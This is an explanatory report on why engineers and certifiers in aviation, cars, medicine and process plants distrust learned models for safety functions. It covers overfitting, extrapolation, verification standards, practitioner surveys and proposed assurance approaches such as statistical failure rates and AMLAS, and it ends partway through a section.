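# Why safety engineers distrust learned models: overfitting, extrapolation and the difficulty of verification

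## Learned models and safety-related engineering

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Companies use such programs to recognise faces and translate text, and some now propose them for safety-related functions, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include braking a car, warning a nurse that a patient is getting worse, and closing a valve before a vessel bursts.

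Many of the engineers, clinicians and certifiers responsible for these functions are reluctant to use learned models for them. They worry that a model may have fitted its training data too closely, that nobody knows how it behaves between and beyond the data points, and that their usual methods of verifying software do not work on it. To judge these worries, a reader needs to know roughly how people build learned models and how they build safety-related software without them.

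### Fitting a model to data

Suppose a household wants to predict how much gas its heating will burn tomorrow. On twelve winter days, with temperatures between 0 and 12 °C, someone writes down the outdoor temperature and the gas used. They pick a formula with adjustable numbers in it, say gas = a + b × temperature, and a computer searches for the a and b that bring the line closest to the twelve points. The adjustable numbers are the parameters, the search is training, and the twelve days are the training data. In general terms, training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

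(1/n) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the formula, xᵢ an input (the temperature on day i), yᵢ the right answer (the gas burnt that day), n the number of examples, and L a measure of how wrong a prediction is, often the squared difference.

Engineers call this supervised learning, because every example comes with its right answer, or label. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, gives the example of an image labeled "pedestrian". For images, the formula is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights are the parameters, and a large network has millions of them.

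The household could instead use a more flexible formula, a polynomial with twelve coefficients. It can pass exactly through all twelve points, including the Sunday when guests stayed and the day somebody left a window open. Its training error is then zero, but its prediction for a thirteenth day may be absurd because the curve was also fitted to the effects of the guests and the open window. This is called overfitting. The model fits incidental features of the training data, so it does worse on new data than on the data it was fitted to. Generalisation means good performance on cases not used in training.

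Developers guard against overfitting by splitting their data. They fit several candidate models on a training set and compare them on a validation set. Choosing the best candidate is itself a mild form of fitting, since it may have scored best by luck. Developers therefore keep back a test set and use it only at the end. The test score estimates how the model will do on further cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, though how far to trust that estimate is disputed.

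In the gas example, a prediction for 5.5 °C is interpolation, because the training data cover that region. A prediction for −15 °C is extrapolation, and the straight line will probably get it wrong, since a boiler at full power cannot burn any more gas however cold it gets. Anybody can see where the data end when there is one input, but specialists disagree about how to draw the boundary when there are a million pixel values. If the family insulates the loft, the result is a distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If the coldest days on record all happened to be Sundays, "Sunday" would predict high gas use. It would be a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold later. The National Academies committee describes a real case, in which a classifier for telling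 bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

Some error remains even when nobody makes a mistake. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and others, attributes this error to three sources. The formula may be unable to fit the true relationship, as when a straight line cannot bend where the boiler reaches its limit. The data are only a sample, and data from twelve other days would have given different parameters. With large models, the search may also stop before it finds the best available parameters.

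A fixed model keeps its parameters after training ends, so every aircraft or scanner of a type runs the same model. A model that keeps learning in use changes its parameters with the data it meets, so evidence gathered before approval no longer applies to the program in use. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis to fixed models as "a reasonable first step towards certification". They also call machine learning fundamentally stochastic, but the chance comes from the sampling of training data and the training run. Once the parameters are fixed, the same input will normally give the same output.

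A model that is fixed during operation can still be replaced. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to process-industry engineers, proposes that a human supervisor monitor the model in use, have it retrained offline when it degrades, and replace it with a re-verified version.

### Four learned functions

In aviation, a typical candidate is a network that finds the runway or other aircraft in a camera image. In cars, it is a pedestrian detector, which automatic emergency braking may depend on. Hospitals use learned models to look for tumours in scans, and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory values. In a chemical plant, a model can use temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate a concentration inside a reactor that no instrument measures continuously. Engineers call such a model a virtual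 or soft sensor.

Engineers can bound the inputs of some of these functions much more tightly than others. Delseny and colleagues cite a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms that all show the same part of the body and were taken under a rigorous capture and calibration procedure, so the images vary mainly with the patients. Images from a street camera are not controlled in this way. Engineers therefore state an operating domain, the conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work, such as only on motorways, in daylight and without fog.

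### How engineers build safety-related software

Myklebust and colleagues use a standard example from the process industry, a pressure vessel with pressure gauges, a programmable controller and a shutdown valve. Developing its software starts well before anyone writes code. In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what can go wrong (a blocked outlet, rising pressure, a burst vessel), how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and the goal is to bring it below a tolerable level. The National Academies committee stresses that this level is a social judgement and differs from one use to another.

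The team then writes requirements, such as "If two of the three gauges show more than 80 bar, close the inlet valve within two seconds." A programmer turns this into a few lines of code, and the team keeps a record linking each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. The team must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. Colleagues then review the program line by line.

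Testers then try 79, 80 and 81 bar, and cases where the gauges disagree. They also measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires more thorough coverage for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Tests must run every statement, then at the next level also take every decision both ways, and for the most critical software also show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

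Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. It has little to do with the validation set in machine learning, and the shared term causes confusion in teams that combine the two fields. Someone outside the development team then assesses the evidence, often presented as an assurance case (called a safety case in many industries), which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After installation, monitoring and maintenance continue for as long as the system runs.

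The method's safety record helps explain why people in these industries are reluctant to abandon it. The National Academies committee cites airline figures for 2022 that imply a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Software practice is only one cause of that safety, alongside pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation.

### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously software must be developed, given the risk. The four fields use different scales.

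| Field | Standards | Grades, least to most rigorous | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ARP4754, DO-178C | Development assurance level (DAL) E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and the system's architecture |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the situation arises, whether the driver can still control it |
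| Medicine | IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | Worst injury that a software failure could cause: none, non-serious, serious or fatal |
| Process plants | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far the function must reduce a risk found in the hazard analysis |

Level A is the strictest grade in aviation but the mildest in cars and medicine. In aviation, "catastrophic" has a fixed meaning, which the training company Sassofia (2023) gives as multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. When developers choose the class for medical software, they must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, notes that manufacturers often misread this rule as a prediction that the software will fail.

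Two of the scales belong to standards that are being revised. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft merges medical classes B and C, leaving two levels. The Johner Institute does not expect it to be published before 2028 or 2029. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the next edition of IEC 61508.

All four scales are based on the assumption that software, which does not wear out, fails because of human mistakes in specification, design or coding, and that stricter procedures leave fewer of these mistakes.

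### Where a learned model breaks the chain

The difficulty begins with writing the requirement, as Delseny and colleagues find when they try to write one for pedestrian detection. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" would include them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and neither word helps a programmer describe one in pixels. They concede that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters most in the tasks where learned models are most useful, because the concept is furthest from the raw data in those tasks. In practice the labelled images supply what the definition lacks, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification.

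Such a specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect an image of every street in every light. According to the National Academies committee, developers bridge these gaps by assuming that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. The assumption is often reasonable, but it isn't written down anywhere as a requirement that someone could check.

Tracing requirements to code also fails for a network. A reviewer can point to the line in the pressure controller that implements the 80-bar rule, but no single weight in a network handles wheelchairs or rain, because each weight contributes a little to many outputs. Line-by-line review fails for the same reason. A reviewer can inspect the short program that does the arithmetic and confirm that the installed weights are the ones training produced, but can learn almost nothing about what the network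 will do by reading the weights. Some learned models are easier to review, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its answer by a series of yes-or-no questions and can be read from top to bottom.

Coverage testing fails in a less obvious way, because it appears to succeed. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, so one photograph can exercise practically every line of it. A team could report full coverage and still not know how the network handles pedestrians at night, since that behaviour depends on the learned numbers rather than the branches of the code. Counting the units' states instead does not help much. In a network of 300 such units, each either passes its sum on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, each with a different formula.

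Testers of ordinary software avoid running so many tests by grouping inputs into classes that the program handles the same way, so that one test is enough for each class. All pressures well below 80 bar, for example, form one class. Delseny and colleagues report that it is not yet clear how to define these classes for a neural network.

Integrity levels also work less well for learned models. Stricter procedures remove human mistakes, but a learned model still gives some wrong answers when the team has done everything correctly. Delseny and colleagues therefore compare the model's error rate with the risk the system can accept. If the model's errors are far rarer than that, the existing standards suffice, because human mistakes dominate. If the two rates are similar, engineers have to control both human mistakes and model errors. If the model's errors are far more common than the system can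 accept, stricter procedures will not help, and designers need a safeguard, a conventional part of the system that limits, overrides or replaces the model's output. For the most dangerous failures on large aircraft, the acceptable rate is below one in a billion flight hours, so designers are likely to need such a safeguard often.

The conventional chain already includes black boxes. Aircraft makers use commercial processors too complex for anyone outside the manufacturer to inspect fully. Delseny and colleagues asked whether the arguments for accepting those processors also apply to learned models, and mostly they do not. A processor has a strictly defined instruction set, years of service in millions of devices, and a published, shrinking list of faults. A network trained for one task on one aircraft type has none of these when it first flies.

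Myklebust and colleagues list the phases that a learned model adds to the process-industry life cycle, including data preparation, training, and monitoring for input drift. They say existing functional-safety standards do not cover these phases. Developers therefore have to make much of the safety case from scratch and persuade someone to accept it.

### Who has to accept it

The developer carries the burden of proof. An independent assessor then examines the evidence and may ask for more. The regulator's role varies by industry. In aviation, the authority approves the aircraft and its systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation authority's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, describes acceptable means of doing so "but not the only means". An applicant with a learned model may propose another route, but must convince the authority's engineers.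 Delseny and colleagues note that car equipment has no certification of its own; a new vehicle model must conform to national and international rules, and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. Medical regulators look at the device and its intended use. In a process plant, much of the decision falls to the company that runs the plant and is exposed to the hazard.

Pilots, drivers, plant operators and clinicians also accept or reject a function in daily use, usually without having seen the assurance case. A nurse who has answered several false sepsis alarms may stop hurrying to the next one, even if the regulator approved the software.

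## What experts in the four fields say about learned models

Researchers have questioned some of the people who build and approve safety-related systems, mostly developers, more of whom work in the car industry than in any other. The broadest survey of opinions on learned models is now nine years old. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with the Swedish car industry and, in July and August 2017, ran an online questionnaire for people working on safety-critical systems in several industries. Forty-nine people answered: 20 from the car industry, 14 from aerospace, five from the process industry and the rest mainly from railways and government.

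Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents said their organisation found it particularly hard to verify and validate features that rely on machine learning, and 20 of them agreed strongly. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. Twenty-nine, not necessarily the same people, also expected learned models in safety-critical applications to become important to their organisation, and eight disagreed. Most respondents therefore expected to have to use the technology rather than rejecting it, but did not yet know how to show that it was safe.

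None of the respondents called themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. Those who knew more tended to rate two problems as more important, the opacity of the models and the huge number of possible inputs, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the concern about them. The rank correlations were 0.61 and 0.54, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. Borg and colleagues take this to mean that outsiders find these two problems hard to grasp. If they are right, teaching engineers about machine learning would increase these worries. Fewer than 40 people rated each problem, so the finding needs repeating.

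The questionnaire also listed five kinds of remedy. Respondents liked simulated test cases best, and 18 called them extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. They put probabilistic methods last. Academic researchers had mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory and probabilistic methods, so the two groups agreed much more on the problems than on the remedies.

### What "robustness" may hide

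Respondents chose their worries from a list of seven that Borg and colleagues had drawn up from the research literature. Robustness ranked highest, with 29 of the 42 people who rated it calling it extremely important. Respondents also thought the other six were important: the size of the input space, opacity, writing requirements, designing tests, combining learned and conventional components, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the model.

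Neither overfitting nor extrapolation was on the questionnaire's list. An engineer who suspected that a pedestrian detector had only learned the streets in its training data had to record that concern under another term, and "robustness" was the obvious choice. The questionnaire's definition of robustness was narrower, covering operation with invalid inputs or under stressful environmental conditions, but people in the workshops used the word loosely to mean something like "something you can trust".

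They discussed a camera that detects animals on the road, and said a robust detector should neither miss an elk nor brake unnecessarily, even at dusk, in rain or facing the sun. A detector that misses an elk at dusk may have overfitted to the animals in its training images, it may never have seen images taken at dusk, or its lens may be dirty. More varied pictures of elk would help with the first problem, pictures taken at dusk with the second, and cleaning the lens with the third. The survey ratings do not distinguish between these concerns, and Borg and colleagues called for a study of what the industry means by robustness.

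Workshop participants came closer to naming extrapolation. They asked whether images from a car's camera could train a model for a truck, whose camera sits higher. They also favoured a monitor that would recognise inputs outside the region covered by the training data and hand control to conventional software.

Some respondents added comments. One in the car industry cited uncertain sensor data, and one in the process industry cited the gap in knowledge between companies and regulators. Three said the main problem was intrinsic non-determinism. Taken literally, that is wrong for a fixed model. They may have been thinking of models that keep learning, or they may have meant that nobody can predict what a model will do with a new input. Another respondent's comment about the "end of predictability" suggests the second reading.

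### Aerospace developers

Overfitting does come up when developers explain their own bugs. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous online survey of people who build systems that act with little or no human control. Of the 99 respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% in the car industry. Nearly half worked on systems whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

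Of the 32 people who answered a question about bugs, 28% had found bugs specific to the autonomous functions. Several suggested causes, including overfitting and underfitting (when a model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data). At most a handful of people mentioned overfitting, but they did so without being prompted.

The same survey is limited evidence about trust in learned models, because only 12% of the autonomous components that respondents described used machine learning. Most ran on explicit rules, planning programs or statistical filters. Lack of human trust caused moderate or major difficulty for only 15% of all the components, against 67% for system complexity and 57% for an uncertain environment. Only about a quarter of the respondents' systems had gone through certification, so most of these developers had never had to defend their work to a certifier. The responses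 are also older than the publication date suggests, since they were collected between April and June 2019.

### Car engineers and the missing specification

Interviews show better than questionnaires why engineers find the work hard. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical systems, mainly in cars and telecommunications, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two were academics who had previously worked in industry. The interviewers asked how teams specify training data and runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a model in use and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

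Six interviewees said they had no requirements for how varied the data should be, or no way to tell when the data set was complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road did not specify what kind of road. Four said they had no guidelines for selecting data, and some teams selected it according to habits that nobody had properly documented.

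Five experts found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One of them noted that ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, sets an acceptable number of hardware faults per hour but no such rate for software. A team using a learned model therefore cannot look up an acceptable rate of wrong answers in the standard.

Five experts had a similar difficulty with monitors, because they could not say which measurements should trigger an alarm. A functional safety manager agreed that the model's confidence in its answer was important, but asked what could actually go wrong. Four experts described the model as a black box. One of them said this was because the supplier would not reveal the details, a problem that might be solved by a better contract but not by advances in machine learning.

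The interviewers chose both subjects, so the study cannot show that training data worry engineers most. But the complaint also came up in workshops that Borg and colleagues held, where participants named writing verifiable low-level requirements as one of their greatest challenges.

Eight years after those workshops, car engineers were still struggling with specifications, and retraining had made the job harder. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. The interviewees worked on perception systems, which turn data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a picture of the road, and their companies included Volvo, Polestar and Scania. When a team retrains a model or fits a new camera, the requirements and tests still describe the old one. Saeeda and Abraham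 call the overdue updates "requirements debt", because they take more work the longer they are put off.

If a new camera has a different resolution or field of view from the old one, for example, engineers have to recalibrate the model that combines the sensors. If they skip this step, they cause a distribution shift, even if the traffic and weather stay the same.

Some of the quotations in the study only weakly support the conclusions drawn from them. To illustrate the claim that updates arrive faster than teams can verify them, Saeeda and Abraham quote a university researcher's remark that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software", but that is true of all software. Retraining a model is harder to verify because it can change every weight at once, so the team cannot limit its new tests to the part it edited.

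### Explanations as evidence for certification

Methods that explain a model's decisions might help assessors who distrust the model because they cannot interpret it. One popular method, SHAP, scores how much each input contributed to a decision. Others highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, which could show a developer that a classifier relies on the snow in a photo rather than the bear.

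For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries between January and March 2024. They recruited people from their own networks who knew about both explanation methods and certification. To protect the experts' identities, they withheld employers and industries, so readers cannot tell whether an answer came from someone in aviation, cars, medicine or process plants.

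All 15 thought transparency important, and a number had used explanation methods successfully to find errors, to check whether a model's reasons were plausible and to understand their data. Even so, most expected the methods to be at most a helpful aid in certification. They had several reasons:

- Two methods can explain the same decision differently, and some methods give a different result when someone runs them again. An assessor who cannot tell which explanation is right has exchanged one black box for another.
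- Almost all the interviewees doubted that anyone could measure how explainable a model is, at least without studies of its users. A standard can hardly set a pass mark for something nobody can measure.
- Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and take it for granted that the evidence is true. An explanation can be false even when the manufacturer submits it in good faith. Someone would then have to check how the manufacturer produced it, and few certifiers know enough to do that.
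- One interviewee with a background in neuroscience compared the explanations to the reasons people give afterwards for an intuitive decision. The only true explanation, in this view, is the whole calculation from input to output, which is open to inspection but far too long for anyone to follow.

Scepticism from specialists in explanation methods counts for more than an outsider's would, because one would expect specialists to overrate the methods. But some of them, especially those who had used the methods successfully, argued that anything that finds defects before release belongs in certification, alongside testing and mathematical proof. The two groups seem to be talking about different jobs. A developer looking for faults, who can check each suspicion, can use an explanation that is right half the time, but an assessor who wants to know that no dangerous fault remains cannot rely on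 it.

Another interviewee said that testing conventional software relies on two assumptions. The first is that a single test covers a whole class of inputs, which is hard to justify for a neural network. The second is that a competent programmer wrote the code and so did not make bizarre mistakes. A programmer might set the pressure valve to close at 81 bar instead of 80, but would be unlikely to write a rule that fails only at 63.7 bar. Nobody wrote the rules inside a learned model, so its mistakes can look random.

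The interviewees put more hope in proofs of particular properties and in models that output uncertainty estimates. They also wanted certifiers to set clear requirements, and developers to use simple, readable models wherever these are good enough. Some thought AI should not be used in high-risk applications at all.

### Process plants and hospitals

*The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) summarizes a roundtable held that October by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a professional body based in Britain. It does not give the number of people who took part. Participants reported that companies widely use learned models to design plants and to spot problems early, but seldom let them control a plant. On the whole they wanted more investment in the technology, but they complained that Britain had no regulatory framework to help them judge whether a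 model was safe enough for plant control. They also complained that very few people understood both machine learning and process control, that banks paid engineers better, and that plants would depend on a handful of technology companies.

Attendees saw promise in bringing the model's developer into the HAZOP, a structured review in which a group goes through a plant section by section and asks how each flow, pressure or temperature could deviate and what would happen if it did. Taking part uses a lot of the developer's time, and attendees doubted that the practice would work on a large scale.

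Neither overfitting nor extrapolation appears in the summary. That is weak evidence that chemical engineers do not worry about them, because IChemE used the document to ask the government for research funding, training and a look at regulation. A model that only advises an operator is also less worrying than one that opens valves.

*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) does discuss the technical worries, though it presents researchers' own views rather than survey results. In the introduction, Su and Lee write that a model trained on one machine, production line or factory often performs poorly on another because the data differ and the new site has few labelled examples. They are writing about manufacturing in general, but a virtual sensor moved from one reactor to another could fail for the same reasons.

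The evidence from medicine is even thinner. None of the six surveys, interview studies and discussions set out to recruit clinicians or makers of medical devices. In the study by Fresz and colleagues, three interviewees complained that researchers pay too little attention to how much time and effort an explanation takes to use. The study also includes a second-hand remark that physicians typically want an explanation only in particular cases. For example, a radiologist might ask why the model flagged a scan that looks clean to her, but not why it agrees with her about other scans. The remark concerns when explanations are useful in daily work, and doesn't address what would persuade a hospital that the model is safe.

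### The fields compared

Borg and colleagues did not publish their ratings by industry, so "robustness" in the row for cars rests on their workshops.

| Field | Chief worries | Evidence or remedy asked for | Conditions for use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and space | System complexity; uncertain surroundings | Not asked directly; developers mostly used simulation, conventional software tests and code review | The system must be prepared for a wrong classification (one manager) | Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues; Borg and colleagues |
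| Cars | Robustness; unspecified training data; updates that outrun verification | Simulated test cases; measures of how varied and complete the data are; guidance on error rates in software | A monitor or "guard rails" around the model, without leaving all of the safety to the monitor | Borg and colleagues; Heyn and colleagues; Saeeda and Abraham |
| Medicine | No direct answers | Explanations in particular cases (second-hand) | None stated | Fresz and colleagues |
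| Process plants | No regulatory framework; too few people with both skills; dependence on a few suppliers | A hazard review that includes the model's developer | None stated; in practice mostly design and monitoring, seldom control | IChemE |

The differences between the rows come largely from who asked the questions. Requirements researchers interviewed the car engineers and heard about requirements, while a professional body that lobbies for its members heard about funding and skills. The rows are therefore weak evidence that car engineers worry about data and chemical engineers do not.

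The samples are also small, and the researchers recruited largely through people they already knew, though Borg and colleagues also advertised in LinkedIn groups. Engineers who want nothing to do with machine learning may well ignore such invitations, and so may those who use it happily and see no problem. Nobody knows which group is more underrepresented. Swedish researchers ran all three studies of car engineers, and Volvo took part in at least two, so the studies agree partly because they drew on the same community.

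The robustness ratings are probably more out of date than the complaints about specification, which recur in the 2025 interviews. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, so an engineer who feared then that a detector would miss pedestrians in the rain may fear it less today. But a more accurate detector does not make it clearer how much rain the training data should contain.

### Distrust of the model and distrust of its makers

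Many of these complaints are about the people and procedures behind a model. A team chooses its data by habit, a supplier keeps the details secret, or engineers postpone their tests until after the next update. A company could fix all of these problems without changing the model's weights. Other complaints are about the model itself, which may miss the elk at dusk or make a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, even if the team kept perfect records of how it collected its images.

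With hand-written software, evidence that engineers worked carefully also serves as evidence about the program, so they rarely need to separate the two. With a learned model, an assessor who has approved the development procedures still has to ask how the model behaves.

After an accident, investigators would need both kinds of information. A railway tester who answered the survey by Borg and colleagues said that it would be critical to trace a failure back to its cause. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said that when the vehicle does something wrong, his team can see what went into the system and what came out, but cannot tell whether it misjudged an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan incorrectly.

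## Four views on admitting learned models to safety functions

Even when a team has worked carefully, someone must decide whether to allow its model in a safety-related system. Engineers and researchers have proposed four policies: keep learned models out of safety-related functions, admit them on statistical evidence that their errors are rare enough, admit them only behind a conventional safeguard, or admit them on their record in use, as regulators do with medicines. Many people combine these policies, and researchers who favor admitting learned models have produced the most detailed evidence against doing so.

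### Keeping learned models out

Supporters of exclusion argue that engineers cannot verify a model if nobody can write down what it should do for every input, and that they should not let lives depend on something they cannot analyse. Some of the certification experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed wanted no AI in high-risk applications. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) cites a table in IEC 61508 that marks artificial intelligence as not recommended for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above.

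Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki do not hold this position, but their paper *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives it its strongest support. They examined the 2011 edition of the car safety standard, which ISO revised in 2018, to find where a learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one.

The deepest conflict concerned specification. ISO 26262 requires checking each development step against its specification, which works only if the specification is complete. A training set is never a complete specification, and it may not even be representative of what the car will meet. The model's agreement with the training examples is not an independent check, because training makes the model agree with them as far as it can. Retraining on the same data may also produce very different weights, which makes it hard to reuse the safety assessment of the earlier version.

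Salay and colleagues then considered the standard's 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that a team would use machine learning only inside units, so they sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether they work unchanged, need adapting or do not apply.

About 14 of the 34 techniques (roughly 40%) do not apply, because they concern the text of a program. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose has no equivalent in a network. A walk-through, in which colleagues follow the code step by step, would need adapting. Testing at boundary values works unchanged, because testers need not know what is inside the component. Fault injection, in which testers break links in the network or change weights at random and observe the effect, also works unchanged. Many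 of the techniques that the standard highly recommends carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

The 40% is weaker support for exclusion than it looks, because Salay and colleagues counted techniques without weighing how much each one adds to safety. They also point out that the same bias towards languages such as C hinders other mature styles of programming. The rule about variable names exists to help reviewers spot mistakes, and Salay and colleagues recommend rewriting the standard's requirements to allow anything that serves the same purpose. But this wouldn't solve the specification problem, since clearer code rules would not define what the model should do at dusk.

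They answer that demanding a complete specification is unreasonable for some functions. People seem to recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. Nobody can completely specify a pedestrian for a hand-written program either, so insisting on a complete specification would rule out pedestrian detection. They would let the standard require conventional programming wherever a function can be fully specified, as it can for the pressure valve, and relax the requirement elsewhere. They would also keep machine learning out of the overall architecture, because an assessor has no separate parts to examine if a single network turns raw camera images into steering commands.

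A supporter of exclusion can accept all this and still leave braking for pedestrians to the driver. Whether that is safer depends on whether drivers brake too late more often than the model would, so even the case for exclusion rests partly on a comparison of error rates.

Other safety researchers object mainly to the pace of adoption. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) described an "uneasy feeling" about the rapid shift to machine learning. They suspected that researchers were putting learned models into safety-critical systems faster than they were studying the risks. They searched 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. To their surprise, the two kinds of work were nearly balanced, with 38 papers using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems and 36 examining the safety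 of systems that contain it.

In two conferences on vehicles and transport, though, they found almost no papers on the safety of machine-learning systems. They had searched those two for machine-learning terms alone, without requiring a word such as "safety" in the title, which increased the number of papers they found on using the technology. The broader search does not explain why one of the conferences had no papers on the safety of such systems in six years.

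### Admitting them on statistical evidence

Researchers who would admit learned models on statistical evidence accept that a model will sometimes be wrong and try to measure how often. Braband, of the rail-equipment maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would include the model's error rate in a calculation that safety engineers already use. Each safety function has a maximum permitted rate of dangerous random failures, which engineers divide among the hardware. Software normally gets no share, but Braband and Schäbe would give the model one. If a function may fail dangerously once in ten million hours and the hardware accounts for 60% of that rate, the model's dangerous errors must stay below four in a hundred million hours.

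The team then has to know the model's error rate, but summary figures can mislead, as Braband and Schäbe show with an example from the statistician Francis Anscombe. In 1973 he constructed four small data sets for which the best-fitting line and the usual statistics agree to at least two decimal places. In one set the points scatter around the line. In another they follow a curve, in a third a single stray point tilts the line, and in the last one distant point determines the slope. An assessor who saw only the statistics could not tell the good fit from the bad ones, so Braband and Schäbe want the assessor to examine the type of model, how the team sampled the data and how it handles outliers.

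They also want the model to classify all its training data correctly, unless the team can calculate its error probability well. Perfect training results are a poor substitute for a known error rate, because the twelve-coefficient polynomial in the gas example passes through every training point too.

#### From a contract to a measured failure rate

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, begins with what he calls a safety contract. It consists of assumptions A about the inputs, such as the weather and the type of road, and guarantees G about the outputs. For a pedestrian detector, G might require the model to find every pedestrian within the critical range at least a set number of times in any N consecutive images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Ideally, the output M(i) would satisfy G for every input i that satisfies A. Nobody can check every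 input, so Burton replaces certainty with a probability:

P( G holds for M(i), given that A holds for i ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the model keeps its side of the contract. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for something as varied as road traffic. In practice a team measures a failure rate on test inputs:

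λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (test inputs that satisfy A)

It then checks that 1 − λ is above AC. This calculation counts every test input equally, so the result depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a detector fails on one image in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. If 10% of the test images are night scenes, the measured failure rate is 0.29%. If the car then does 40% of its driving at night, the real rate is 0.86%, about three times as high, although the model has not changed and the test was done correctly.

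Burton therefore expects that a measured failure rate will usually not be enough. He also calls for evidence about how the errors are distributed, because a braking system can tolerate one missed image but not ten in a row. A team should also measure what share of the remaining errors its monitors catch during operation. If the argument is still weak, the team changes the training data, the type of model or the operating domain and repeats the cycle. For many applications, Burton expects that no argument will be convincing until the developers restrict where the system may operate or accept that it will be available less often.

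However much evidence the team collects, it still has to generalize from the cases it examined to those it did not. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" and wants to make it as small as possible. He also concedes that the method had not yet produced agreement. He says safety specialists had described the structure of the argument but not what evidence would be enough, while machine-learning researchers had improved individual measurements without showing whether these led to an acceptable level of safety.

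#### Building the assurance case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for writing such an argument. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that the team fills in with its own evidence.

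The team starts with the hazards of the whole system. For a car approaching a crossing, the system requirement might be that from 50 metres away the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The team then has to turn "correct position" into something a model developer can measure and a tester can check on every labelled image. Since the detector draws a rectangle around each pedestrian, the team can require that no rectangle be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole pedestrian.

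Hawkins and colleagues want teams to control data roughly as they control code, with written requirements, a log of decisions and a check of the finished data set. Their example is a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team would have to collect an example or explain why the gap does not matter.

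They also cite a model built by DeepMind, Google's AI company, to detect acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. A written requirement for balance would have exposed the imbalance before training.

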